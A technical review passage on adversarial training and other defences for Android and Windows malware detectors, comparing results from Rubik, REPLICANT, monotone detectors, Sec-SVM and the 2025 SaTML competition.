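Studies that disagree about adversarial training usually differ in several settings at once, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of these settings by training more than 1,000 Android detectors. Their framework, Rubik, varies the budget, the strength and realism of the training attack, the share of malware that the attack alters, the type of model and the feature set.

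### The setup

The researchers used two collections of apps. DREBIN20 has 135,708 benign and 15,765 malicious apps from 2016 to 2018. APIGraph has 290,505 benign and 32,089 malicious apps from 2012 to 2018. In both, an app counts as benign only if none of VirusTotal's antivirus products flags it. An app counts as malware if at least 4 products flag it in DREBIN20, or at least 15 in APIGraph, so APIGraph leaves out more doubtful cases.

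They represented each app with one of two sets of binary features. The DREBIN set is very large and sparse, while RAMDA is a small, dense selection of permissions, API calls and intents that also appears in Bostani's thesis.

The three models were a deep neural network, a linear support vector machine and a decision tree. To train all three the same way, the researchers built the linear model as a single-layer network and chose a type of tree that gradient descent can train. That tree had a maximum depth of five, so it poorly represents the random forest of a hundred ordinary trees that Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened.

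Four attacks supplied the training examples:

- PGD, adapted to Android features;
- JSMA, a gradient-based attack from work on images, which Grosse and colleagues had adapted into their benign-output search;
- PK-Greedy, the code-transplanting attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, in which the attacker knows everything about the detector;
- EvadeDroid, in which the attacker can only submit apps and see the detector's output.

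PGD and JSMA alter only feature vectors, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid alter the apps themselves. The researchers tested the hardened detectors only against the two realistic attacks, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid.

Bostani and colleagues calculated that trying every combination of settings would require 26,880 models. They counted the choice between PGD and JSMA twice, so half as many would be enough, but that is still far too many. They therefore held some settings fixed while varying others. In the main budget experiment, for example, the training attack always altered half of the malware.

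### Relative robustness

In most tests, the attacker had the same budget as the attack used in training. When that budget is small, the test is easy, because an attacker who may change only five features often fails against an ordinary detector too. Robust accuracy alone then overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because it includes protection that comes from the limit on the attacker.

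The 2024 version of the study subtracts the part of the detection rate that comes from the budget itself. Suppose an ordinary detector catches 40% of altered malware when a budget limits the attacker's changes and 5% when there is no limit. The budget accounts for 35 points, so a hardened detector that catches 75% under the same budget is credited with 40%.

Relative robustness divides the gain from training by the room that was left for it:

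$$R_{\text{rel}} = 100\cdot\frac{R_h - R_o}{100 - R_o}$$

R_h and R_o are the robust accuracies, in per cent, of the hardened and ordinary models against the same attack. If training raises robust accuracy from 20% to 60%, it gains 40 of the 80 points available, for a score of 50. An increase from 50% to 80% is smaller but has a higher score, 60, because it gains 30 of the 50 points available.

The score is the percentage by which training reduces the evasion rate. Retraining Dyrmishi and colleagues' Windows detector on AIMED's working files scores 80, and retraining it on PGD vectors scores about 2. The score becomes unstable when the ordinary detector already does well. For example, a rise in the detection rate from 96% to 98% scores 50, although it may amount to only a few files.

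Relative robustness does not correct for false alarms, so the results need to be read together with the F1 scores on unaltered apps.

### Budget and type of model

A larger budget harmed the linear model most. With DREBIN features, its F1 score fell from 86.1% to 72.6% when PGD could change 100 features. The table gives F1 scores (%) on unaltered DREBIN20 apps for ordinary models and models trained on three of the attacks. Budgets differ between rows because the researchers chose a budget at which PK-Greedy was most successful for each model and feature set.

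| Features | Model | Budget | Ordinary | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Deep network | 50 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN | Linear | 100 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 70 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RAMDA | Deep network | 90 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA | Linear | 25 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| RAMDA | Decision tree | 75 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

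The deep networks lost at most 1.5 points. The linear model with RAMDA features lost almost 20 points at a budget of only 25, and the decision tree also lost much more with RAMDA than with DREBIN features.

Bostani and colleagues had expected linear models to do badly because they are inflexible. When such a model moves its boundary to catch one adversarial example, it may undo the adjustment it made for an earlier one. Another possible reason is that a linear detector has a single weight for each feature that applies to every app. If altered malware often contains a benign-looking feature, training pushes that feature's weight towards zero, and the benign apps that contain it become harder to recognize. A deep network can treat the same feature differently depending on what else the app contains.

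The linear DREBIN model had a lower F1 score but became more robust as PGD's budget grew. The robustness of the deep networks and trees rose and fell with no clear trend as the budget increased.

Robustness alone is a poor guide to a detector's usefulness, as the linear RAMDA model shows. Trained on PGD with budgets of 50 to 60, it caught 75% to 78% of the malware altered by PK-Greedy, more than the deep network did under the same conditions, but its F1 score was only about 51%. If one app in ten were malicious, a detector with that F1 score that caught 90% of unaltered malware would also flag about 18% of benign apps. Bostani and colleagues therefore consider linear models hardened with PGD or JSMA unusable, however robust they are.

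Because 100 changes are few in a feature space as large as DREBIN's, the researchers also tried PGD budgets from 100 to 800 in training, while keeping the attackers' budgets between 5 and 100. The deep network improved slightly against EvadeDroid and the tree improved somewhat against PK-Greedy, but the linear model gained nothing. Overall, these very large budgets had a negligible or negative effect. A larger perturbation set helps little if the training attack searches parts of it that attackers never reach.

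### Stronger and weaker training examples

In a comparison on ten malware samples, PGD's adversarial examples had a higher loss than JSMA's, meaning that the detector was more confident that they were benign. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 increased PGD's loss but hardly changed JSMA's. A likely reason is that JSMA stops once the detector labels the malware benign, as Grosse and colleagues' version does, and leaves the rest of its budget unused. This would also explain why most of the linear RAMDA model's drop in F1 score under JSMA had already occurred at a budget of 5.

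Training on the examples with the higher loss often didn't produce the better detector, although the min-max objective implies that it should. On DREBIN20, training with JSMA gave higher robustness than training with PGD in 137 of 240 comparisons across the three models, two feature sets and 20 budgets. On APIGraph, JSMA was often the better choice for deep networks with either feature set. The main exception was the linear model with DREBIN features, where PGD gave more robustness but lowered the F1 score more.

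137 out of 240 is only 57%, and neighbouring budgets are not independent trials, so the weaker attack was probably about as good as the stronger one rather than better. Bostani and colleagues go further and conclude that finding the true maximum of the loss is less urgent than much of the earlier work assumed. *PAD*, for example, was designed around that problem.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because it doesn't isolate the effect of a higher loss. PGD and JSMA also choose different features and may change different numbers of them. A better test would use one attack for all the models and stop it early for half of them, much as Lucas and colleagues did when they trained on shortened attacks.

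### The share of altered malware

The researchers fixed the budget at 50 and varied the share of malware that the training attack altered in each pass, using 20%, 60% and 100%. A larger share generally made the detectors more robust. Deep networks adapted with almost no loss of performance on clean data. With DREBIN features and a large enough share, the linear model's robust accuracy rose above 60%, but its F1 score fell as the share grew.

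Raising the share also helped the deep networks and trees at budgets where they had previously done poorly. The two settings therefore interact, and if a large budget doesn't work, the developer may have altered too small a share of the malware. Bostani and colleagues recommend, at least for linear models, a share large enough to shape the decision boundary but smaller than the whole batch. They give no figure for this share, and three values at one budget would hardly be enough to find it.

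### Small and dense feature sets

Detectors with RAMDA features were often more robust than those with DREBIN features. Of the 20 deep networks trained with JSMA at different budgets on DREBIN20, 18 scored above 50% against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features, compared with 12 with DREBIN features. These scores exclude the robustness that ordinary detectors already have because the attacker's budget is limited. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a small feature space has fewer regions where malware can evade detection, so the training attack can find a larger share of them.

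Even before any hardening, both models did worse with the small RAMDA feature set than with DREBIN features. The deep network's F1 score was 82.8% with RAMDA and 88.9% with DREBIN, and the linear model's was almost 15 points lower with RAMDA.

The experiment also compared only two feature sets, so it can't show whether size, density or the particular choice of features matters. In Bostani's own thesis, by contrast, detectors hardened in feature space resisted transplanted code much better with DREBIN features than with RAMDA features. The budgets and robustness measures differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the advantage of small, dense feature sets is probably less general than the Rubik results alone suggest.

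### Realistic training attacks

The researchers compared realistic and unrealistic training attacks only on DREBIN20 because altering real apps takes so long. The figures below are percentage-point gains in robust accuracy over the ordinary model.

With DREBIN features, a deep network trained on PK-Greedy, a realistic attack, gained 63.6 points against PK-Greedy but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid, another realistic attack. When trained on JSMA, an unrealistic attack that does not modify actual apps, the network gained 59.3 points against PK-Greedy and 48.4 against EvadeDroid.

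The order changed with RAMDA features. A deep network trained on EvadeDroid gained 86.0 points against PK-Greedy and 84.8 against EvadeDroid, and its F1 score stayed within about half a point of the ordinary network's. Bostani and colleagues think EvadeDroid's blind search covers a small feature space more evenly than a gradient-following attack, which may keep returning to the same weak spots. In the large DREBIN space, a blind search finds too little. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid scored about 42% against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features and less than 1% with DREBIN features.

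Training on the realistic attacks did little damage to any model's clean performance. With EvadeDroid, all six F1 scores were either higher than those of the ordinary models or less than a point lower. The researchers explain that impossible vectors create artificial overlap between malware and benign apps and make the model defend regions where no real malware can appear. That may well be right for the linear RAMDA model, which lost almost 20 points with PGD and less than half a point with PK-Greedy. With DREBIN features, however, linear models and trees gained very little robustness from the realistic attacks, so they may have kept their F1 scores because they learned almost nothing from the adversarial examples.

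Bostani and colleagues call the benefit of realizable examples "conditional" in the abstract of the revised version. For deep networks in these experiments, the benefit depended on the feature set.

### Overlap between training and attack

Training on one realistic attack can fail to protect a detector against another. Bostani and colleagues propose that a detector resists an attack if the training attack altered the same features. To check this, they counted how many malware samples each feature helped to disguise during training and during the test attack, then plotted the two counts against each other. Features that both attacks alter often appear in the upper right of the plot, and features that only the test attack alters appear in the upper left.

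For the RAMDA network trained on EvadeDroid, the plots had a cluster in the upper right for both test attacks. The network trained on JSMA was also fairly robust, and its plots were similar. The idea also fits two results on Windows malware. Erdemir and colleagues' mask succeeded, while Dyrmishi and colleagues' altered vectors, whose changes matched AIMED's poorly, failed.

The plots are a weak test of this explanation, though, because the four in the 2024 version all come from networks that training had made robust. The case that most needs explaining is the DREBIN network that withstood PK-Greedy but failed against EvadeDroid. If overlap is the reason, the upper right corner of its plot against EvadeDroid should be empty. Comparing a single overlap score for each trained model with its robustness would be an even better test, since it could show how much of the variation in robustness overlap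 explains.

Overlap is also hard to use in advance because a defender can measure it only against existing attacks. EvadeDroid's success in training suggests that covering many features may be safer than matching one known attack.

### Smooth decision boundaries

A smooth decision boundary may be another sign of robustness. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) introduced a measure of smoothness for image classifiers, based on the share of random points at a fixed distance from an example that the model labels differently from the example. A high share means the boundary is rough there. The experiments used 1,000 random points around each of 10,000 test images. Models with rough boundaries around the test images were also easier to attack. These included models trained on blends of two images, although they made fewer errors on ordinary images.

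Bostani and colleagues adapted the measure to malware and found no such pattern. They compared models trained on PGD with RAMDA features at three neighbouring budgets. The table shows roughness on the left and robust accuracy against PK-Greedy, in per cent, on the right.

| Model | Roughness, budget 50 | Budget 55 | Budget 60 | Robust accuracy, budget 50 | Budget 55 | Budget 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
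| Deep network | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Linear | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| Decision tree | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 58.1 | 18.8 | 49.2 |

The tree at budget 55 has the smoothest boundary of all nine models and by far the lowest robust accuracy. This case refutes the rule that a smoother boundary always means a more robust detector, but it is not enough to support the researchers' claim that smoothness and robustness are unrelated. They picked this range of budgets because the tree's robustness collapsed in it, and the deep network's roughness barely varied.

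A simpler reason to distrust the measure is that it relies on random changes, while an attacker searches for harmful ones. A decision boundary can look smooth in almost every random direction and still be close to a sample in the few directions an attacker would choose.

### How far the results overturn earlier findings

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute their different results for malware, botnets and text to differences between the attacks in each domain. The Rubik results challenge this explanation, because Bostani and colleagues got differences just as large within Android malware by changing the model or the feature set. A result for one detector therefore shouldn't be read as a result for malware in general. Bostani and colleagues also criticize Dyrmishi and colleagues for using a single test attack. In the Rubik experiments, the PK-Greedy network would have looked successful if tested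 only against PK-Greedy.

The Android experiments with JSMA don't show that Dyrmishi and colleagues were wrong about their Windows detector, because the experiments included no hardened random forest or Windows detector. Unrealistic examples also differ in how far they are from anything an attacker could produce. With binary Android features, many single additions correspond to something an attacker could add to an app, whereas PGD on Windows files slightly changed thousands of numerical features that depend on one another. JSMA's vectors may therefore have been more realistic than PGD's.

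Lucas and colleagues found that training on broken files harmed their deep network's clean performance, whereas the Android networks kept their F1 scores after training on PGD or JSMA examples. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Lucas and colleagues measured the harm at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an F1 score at the usual threshold may not show it.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Bostani and colleagues noticed that training the same model twice with the same settings gave different F1 scores, and they recommend fixing the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. This makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how the result would change with another seed. The tree's robust accuracy went from 58.1% to 18.8% and back up to 49.2% as the budget rose in steps of 5, and the budget alone is unlikely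 to explain these swings. Repeating each setting with several seeds would have multiplied the computing time, which was already half a year.

The researchers argue that adversarial training doesn't depend on the platform because it works only on feature vectors. This is true of the training procedure, but the changes an attacker can make depend heavily on the platform, and so does the overlap their explanation relies on. Both feature sets were binary and static. The researchers leave numerical features, such as EMBER's byte counts, and graphs of a program's structure to future work.

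## How hardened detectors fare against new attacks, later malware and other defences

In the Rubik experiments, a network trained on one realistic attack withstood that attack but failed against another. Deployed detectors face this problem continually, because attackers invent new methods, and malware and benign software both change. *REPLICANT* tests hardened Android detectors against both new attacks and changes in software.

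### Training on more varied examples

The study compares two attacks used for adversarial training. The older one, by Pierazzi and colleagues, greedily adds whichever piece of benign code lowers the malware score most. The newer one uses reinforcement learning to develop a general strategy for choosing such pieces.

Both attacks choose from the same 3,143 pieces of code, and the researchers know in advance which DREBIN features each piece switches on. They can therefore compute an altered vector without building the app:

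$$\bar{x} = x \vee o_1 \vee \dots \vee o_k$$

Here oᵢ marks the features that piece i adds, including side effects, and ∨ means "or", applied feature by feature. The result always lies in the add-only set, but it contains only combinations of additions that real code produces. Training on such vectors takes only slightly more computation than other feature-space training and is much more realistic, provided that a piece has the same effect in every app.

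Hardening took 15 rounds. In each round, the researchers used the training attack to search for versions of the training malware that evaded the detector, added these to the data and retrained the detector. The learning attack started afresh every round, and they kept the evasive versions it produced throughout its learning process. The greedy attack always follows the same path, so its examples vary less.

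The apps came from Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. The researchers hardened seven detectors and attacked them with malware from the two years after the training period. Both test attacks had full access to the detector, and the test included only malware that all the detectors caught before it was altered. The table gives evasion rates as percentages.

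| Detector | New attack, trained on new | New attack, trained on old | Old attack, trained on new | Old attack, trained on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 9.8 | 99.9 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| Linear with evenly spread weights (Sec-SVM) | 8.9 | 48.4 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 77.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Plain deep network | 7.2 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA's network | 16.0 | 86.9 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
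| HCC (a network that learns to group similar apps) | 18.2 | 25.7 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
| DRMD (a detector trained by reinforcement learning) | 7.6 | 86.4 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 62.4 | 16.3 | 35.6 |

Training on the new attack kept average evasion below 17% for both test attacks. The new attack succeeded more than six times as often against a detector trained on the old one. *REPLICANT* attributes the difference to the variety of the training examples, which is plausible. But an attack that always follows the same path may also produce fewer examples, so the number of examples could explain part of the difference.

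Results differed widely between detectors, which the averages don't show. For the plain deep network, the choice of training attack hardly mattered. After either kind of training, HCC missed about half of the malware altered by the old attack. Training on the old attack did not help the ordinary linear model, which that attack still evaded every time.

Hardening with the new attack lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%, and hardening with the old attack lowered it to 77.3%. As in the Rubik experiments, the scores of linear models dropped sharply. Sec-SVM, for example, fell from 78.7% to 60.8% with the new attack, while the random forest lost 1.5 points and the plain deep network lost nothing. F1 scores don't show how many of the extra errors were false alarms.

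### Changes the defender has not trained on

The researchers then repeated the hardening with only half of the code pieces. When limited to the same half, the new attack evaded detectors trained on it 8.7% of the time. This rate rose to 91.3% as the researchers gave the attackers the remaining pieces in five steps. Against detectors trained on the old attack, the new attack's evasion rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The more varied training, on the new attack, kept evasion lower at every step, but by the end the difference was only about five points.

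The likely reason is that the extra pieces brought in features that the training attack had never altered. This fits Bostani and colleagues' explanation that protection depends on overlap between the features altered in training and those altered by the new attack. If so, a detector trained on an attack that can add any feature, such as JSMA in the Rubik tests, could hold up better here, even though many of that attack's vectors match no program, but the experiment did not include such a detector.

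### Later malware and monthly updates

Drift lowered detection performance far more than hardening did. Ordinary detectors began with an average F1 score of 80.4% but averaged only 26.7% over three years. Hardening with the new attack raised the three-year average to 29.5% and improved four of the seven detectors. The researchers suggest that training on altered malware partly prepares a detector for variants it has not seen. Bostani's learned rules, however, made a detector less accurate on newer apps.

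The usual remedy is to keep updating the detector. In active learning, an analyst labels the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence, and the developer retrains the detector with those labels. *REPLICANT* allows 400 labels a month, or roughly one app in twelve. It also tests robust updates, which run one round of hardening on each month's malware and add the versions that evade detection to the new training data. The figures below are three-year averages, in per cent.

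| Detector | F1 score | Evasion, attacker with full knowledge | Evasion, attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary, updated | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardened, ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Hardened, robust updates | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary updates restored much of the detection but let about a fifth of the altered malware through again, probably because the new data contained no altered examples. Robust updates kept nearly all of the restored detection and the resistance to altered malware.

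However, the evasion rates in this table are much too low to describe a current attacker, because the attackers learned their strategies during the training period and never adapted. An attacker who learned against the hardened detectors evaded them 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the table. The table shows that robust updates preserve protection against old attacks, but not that they keep up with new ones.

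Updates also depend on correct labels. A developer who labels new files with another detector's verdicts will record altered malware as benign whenever it fools that detector. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured the effect of such wrong labels. They used five existing tools to make about 78,000 altered Windows files, with one set sorted by malware family and another by type, such as trojans. They retrained a decision-tree detector that uses EMBER features, with altered files making up 0.1% to 20% of the training data.

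Before retraining, 26.1% of the altered test files evaded the detector in the family set and 72.9% in the type set. Retraining with correctly labelled altered files lowered both rates. It had almost no effect on performance on unaltered files. In the family set, the F1 score was 0.9960 without altered files and 0.9959 when they made up a fifth of the data. Wrongly labelled altered files raised both evasion rates. When all of them were labelled "benign", evasion in the family set rose to 92.8% even though they made up only 0.5% of the data. Even when four fifths of the labels were correct, evasion in that set was higher than before retraining. The F1 score barely changed in these cases, so a developer who tested only unaltered files would not notice the rise in evasion.

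The benefit was shown only for known attacks. The same tools made the training and test files, and nobody ran new attacks against the retrained detectors. The detector trained on the family set had also learned a narrow range of malware and caught only 27.5% of the unaltered malware in the other set.

### Detectors whose score cannot fall

All of this retraining is meant to keep up with the features attackers choose to add. With a monotone detector, it doesn't matter which features they add, because additions cannot lower the malware score f. If x′ has every feature of x and possibly more, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

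In an invented example, detectors use two features. Feature a is 1 if an app sends text messages, and b is 1 if it has a settings screen, which is more common in benign apps. An ordinary linear detector computes 2a − 1.5b and flags apps that score at least 1. A monotone linear detector cannot have negative weights, so here it ignores b and computes 2a.

| App | [a,b] | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
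|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | [1,0] | 2.0, flagged | 2.0, flagged |
| The same malware with a settings screen | [1,1] | 0.5, missed | 2.0, flagged |
| Benign messaging app | [1,1] | 0.5, passed | 2.0, false alarm |
| The malware without its text messages | [0,0] | 0.0, missed | 0.0, missed |

Adding a settings screen doesn't fool the monotone detector, but the detector raises a false alarm because it can't count a settings screen as evidence that an app is benign. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who removes feature a and finds another way to do harm.

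Within its scope, a monotone detector's guarantee is stronger than any that adversarial training offers. It covers any number of additions by an attacker with full knowledge, and it doesn't depend on a search for attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that the guarantee extends to real programs if no change available to the attacker can lower any feature's value. Conversely, it proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably re-encoded features. The re-encoding may depend on the robust detector's own scores, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

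The condition on features often fails, as it does for EMBER's normalized histograms. In a test with eight attacks on Windows malware, monotone decision trees with EMBER features had a robust accuracy of 73.5%, slightly below the 75.0% of ordinary trees. With the paper's own 40 features, chosen because attackers can hardly lower them, robust accuracy was 100% for monotone trees and 99.0% for ordinary trees, but the monotone trees had a much lower area under the ROC curve (76.2%, compared with 92.3%).

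Adversarial training looked better in the same study. Training on 1,033 adversarial examples raised robust accuracy with EMBER features to about 95% without reducing the area under the curve. A simpler method discarded every feature whose value the attacks had lowered in those examples. It reached 100% robust accuracy even with ordinary decision trees, though their area under the curve fell from 97.5% to 93.8%. Both methods learned from examples of attacks, so their results are little evidence of how they would fare against an attacker with different tools.

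### What monotone detection costs

Herzog and colleagues measured how much monotonicity lowers F1 scores on Hypercube over 30 months of testing, with 400 new labels a month. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for ordinary and monotone versions of four detectors.

| Design | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Plain deep network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
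| Herzog and colleagues' own | 48.1 | 38.4 |

An attacker who knew the model and could insert up to 100 pieces of benign code evaded the ordinary versions at least 96% of the time but never evaded the monotone versions.

The loss is so large partly because a monotone detector can't flag malware without also flagging every benign app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of the malware when the detector uses the usual 10,000 DREBIN features, but only 3% when it uses every feature in the app.

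Their own design, MalSets, therefore has no fixed list of features. It turns the text of each feature s into a row of 200 numbers φⱼ(s), takes the largest value in each position, and adds up the results:

$$f(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\,\max_{s\in S}\varphi_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

S is the set of features in the app and b is a constant. Adding a feature to S can raise a maximum but never lower one, so only the final weights wⱼ have to be non-negative, whereas in a plain deep network every weight does. MalSets can also use features that first appear after training, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year.

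The monotone version of MalSets still scores almost ten points below the ordinary version. To test whether the protection is worth this loss, Herzog and colleagues had an attacker alter every malicious app from January 2022 onward. The altered apps entered the monthly updates with their correct labels, so the updates amounted to adversarial retraining on live attacks. The ordinary linear model's F1 score fell to zero and the plain deep network's to 17.4%. The ordinary version of MalSets did much better, as its evasion rate dropped to 24.5% and its F1 score was 36.7%, compared with 38.4% for the monotone version.

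The gap widened when the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was confident it was benign, so that analysts were less likely to see it. The ordinary version then scored 30.3%, while the monotone version's score did not change. On these figures, the monotone version is the better choice for a developer who can update every month only if attackers alter most of the malware.

### Attackers who remove or replace features

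According to Herzog and colleagues, removing malicious features without breaking the malware is an open problem. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, explain that this is difficult on Android because a mistake in removing a single API call can make the app crash. But attackers can remove some features by renaming components or hiding text such as network addresses. A monotone detector that relies on such a feature has no guarantee once an attacker removes it.

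Replacing a feature combines removal with addition. If an attacker swaps one API call for an equivalent one, the first count falls by 1 and the second rises by 1. Neither a monotone detector nor the add-only set allows for this, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* uses this idea in ERDALT, which places a linear layer L in front of a monotone network. Training pushes the layer to satisfy

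$$L(\delta)\ge 0$$

for every change δ in a collection of example attacks, so that none of them lowers the network's input. ERDALT had a robust accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and a slightly larger area under the ROC curve. The guarantee holds only if the examples include every kind of change the attacker can make, which is the same weakness that *REPLICANT* exposed in adversarial training.

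Sec-SVM, which dates from 2017, handles additions and removals alike. Demontis and colleagues observed that a linear detector's score can fall by no more than its largest weight for each feature changed:

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_1}\;\le\;\max_j|w_j|$$

Sec-SVM trains an ordinary linear classifier with upper and lower limits on each weight, so that an attacker has to change more features to evade it. For example, if malware scores 2 points above the threshold, two changes may be enough when the largest weight is 1, but the attacker needs at least 20 when no weight exceeds 0.1. The limits can be tighter for features that attackers change easily.

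Transplanted code still defeats these limits because one piece can change many features at once. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, Pierazzi and colleagues' attack evaded Sec-SVM every time. The limits may work better alongside adversarial training. In *REPLICANT*, after hardening with the old attack, Sec-SVM missed about half of the altered malware, while the linear model without limits missed all of it.

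### The 2025 competition

Most of these defences were evaluated on tests their inventors designed. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organized a public competition for Android detectors at the 2025 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML), with separate tracks for altered feature vectors, altered apps and drift. *DeepTrust*, by the winners of the first track, describes the rules and results.

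Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The first two tracks tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and excluded any with a false positive rate above 1%. In the first track, the attacker knew the DREBIN features, saw the detector's scores and could query it without limit. The detector that caught the most malware after 100 changes won.

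DeepTrust combines two neural networks that differ in their adversarial training. The "strong" network was trained on apps with up to 100 changes each, and the "weak" one on apps with up to 75 changes, using fewer search steps. DeepTrust flags an app if its score is at least 0.78 from the strong network or at least 0.5 from the weak one. Otherwise, it applies a threshold of 0.5 to the strong network's score, unless an anomaly detector supports the weak network's classification of the app as benign. The table gives the percentage of malware that each detector caught. The last two networks in the table were not competition entries, and the strong one would have exceeded the false-positive limit.

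| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| DREBIN's linear classifier | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Weak network alone | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Strong network alone | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |

DeepTrust caught more than three times as much malware after 100 changes as Sec-SVM, the next best entry, but still missed four fifths of the malware. The weak network did no better overall than Sec-SVM at the same false positive rate, so adversarial training alone did not guarantee an advantage over a linear model from 2017. The strong network was much more robust, but it flagged nearly four times as many benign apps. Raising its threshold to meet the false positive limit would have made the comparison fairer.

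The benefit of combining networks is also uncertain. DeepTrust used almost all of its allowed false positives, while Sec-SVM used less than half. In a separate experiment, a similar combination of a hardened and an ordinary network raised detection from 31.4% to 40.1% after 25 changes, but by less than one percentage point after 100. It also raised the false positive rate from 1.1% to 1.7%. *DeepTrust* explains that the attacker's search is harder because the attacker can't tell which network produced a score. An attack designed for the combination might find evading vectors that this search missed.

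In the second track, the attacker altered the apps themselves, without knowing the detector or its features, and could change at most 100 features. DeepTrust was not an official entrant, but in the same test it caught 77.7% of the altered malware, almost as much as the 78.3% it caught without an attack. The best official entry caught 35.8%, Sec-SVM 11.7% and DREBIN's classifier 3.8%. DeepTrust therefore resisted real altered apps even though its adversarial training altered only feature vectors, at least when the attacker knew little about it. The results don't include either of its networks alone, so it is unclear how much of this protection came from adversarial training and how much from combining the networks.

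The third track measured F1 scores over four successive test periods from 2020 to 2022, with no limit on false positives. DREBIN's classifier, which had failed against the attacks, came first with 79.3%. DeepTrust came second with 78.2%, so hardening lowered its score on later apps by about one point.
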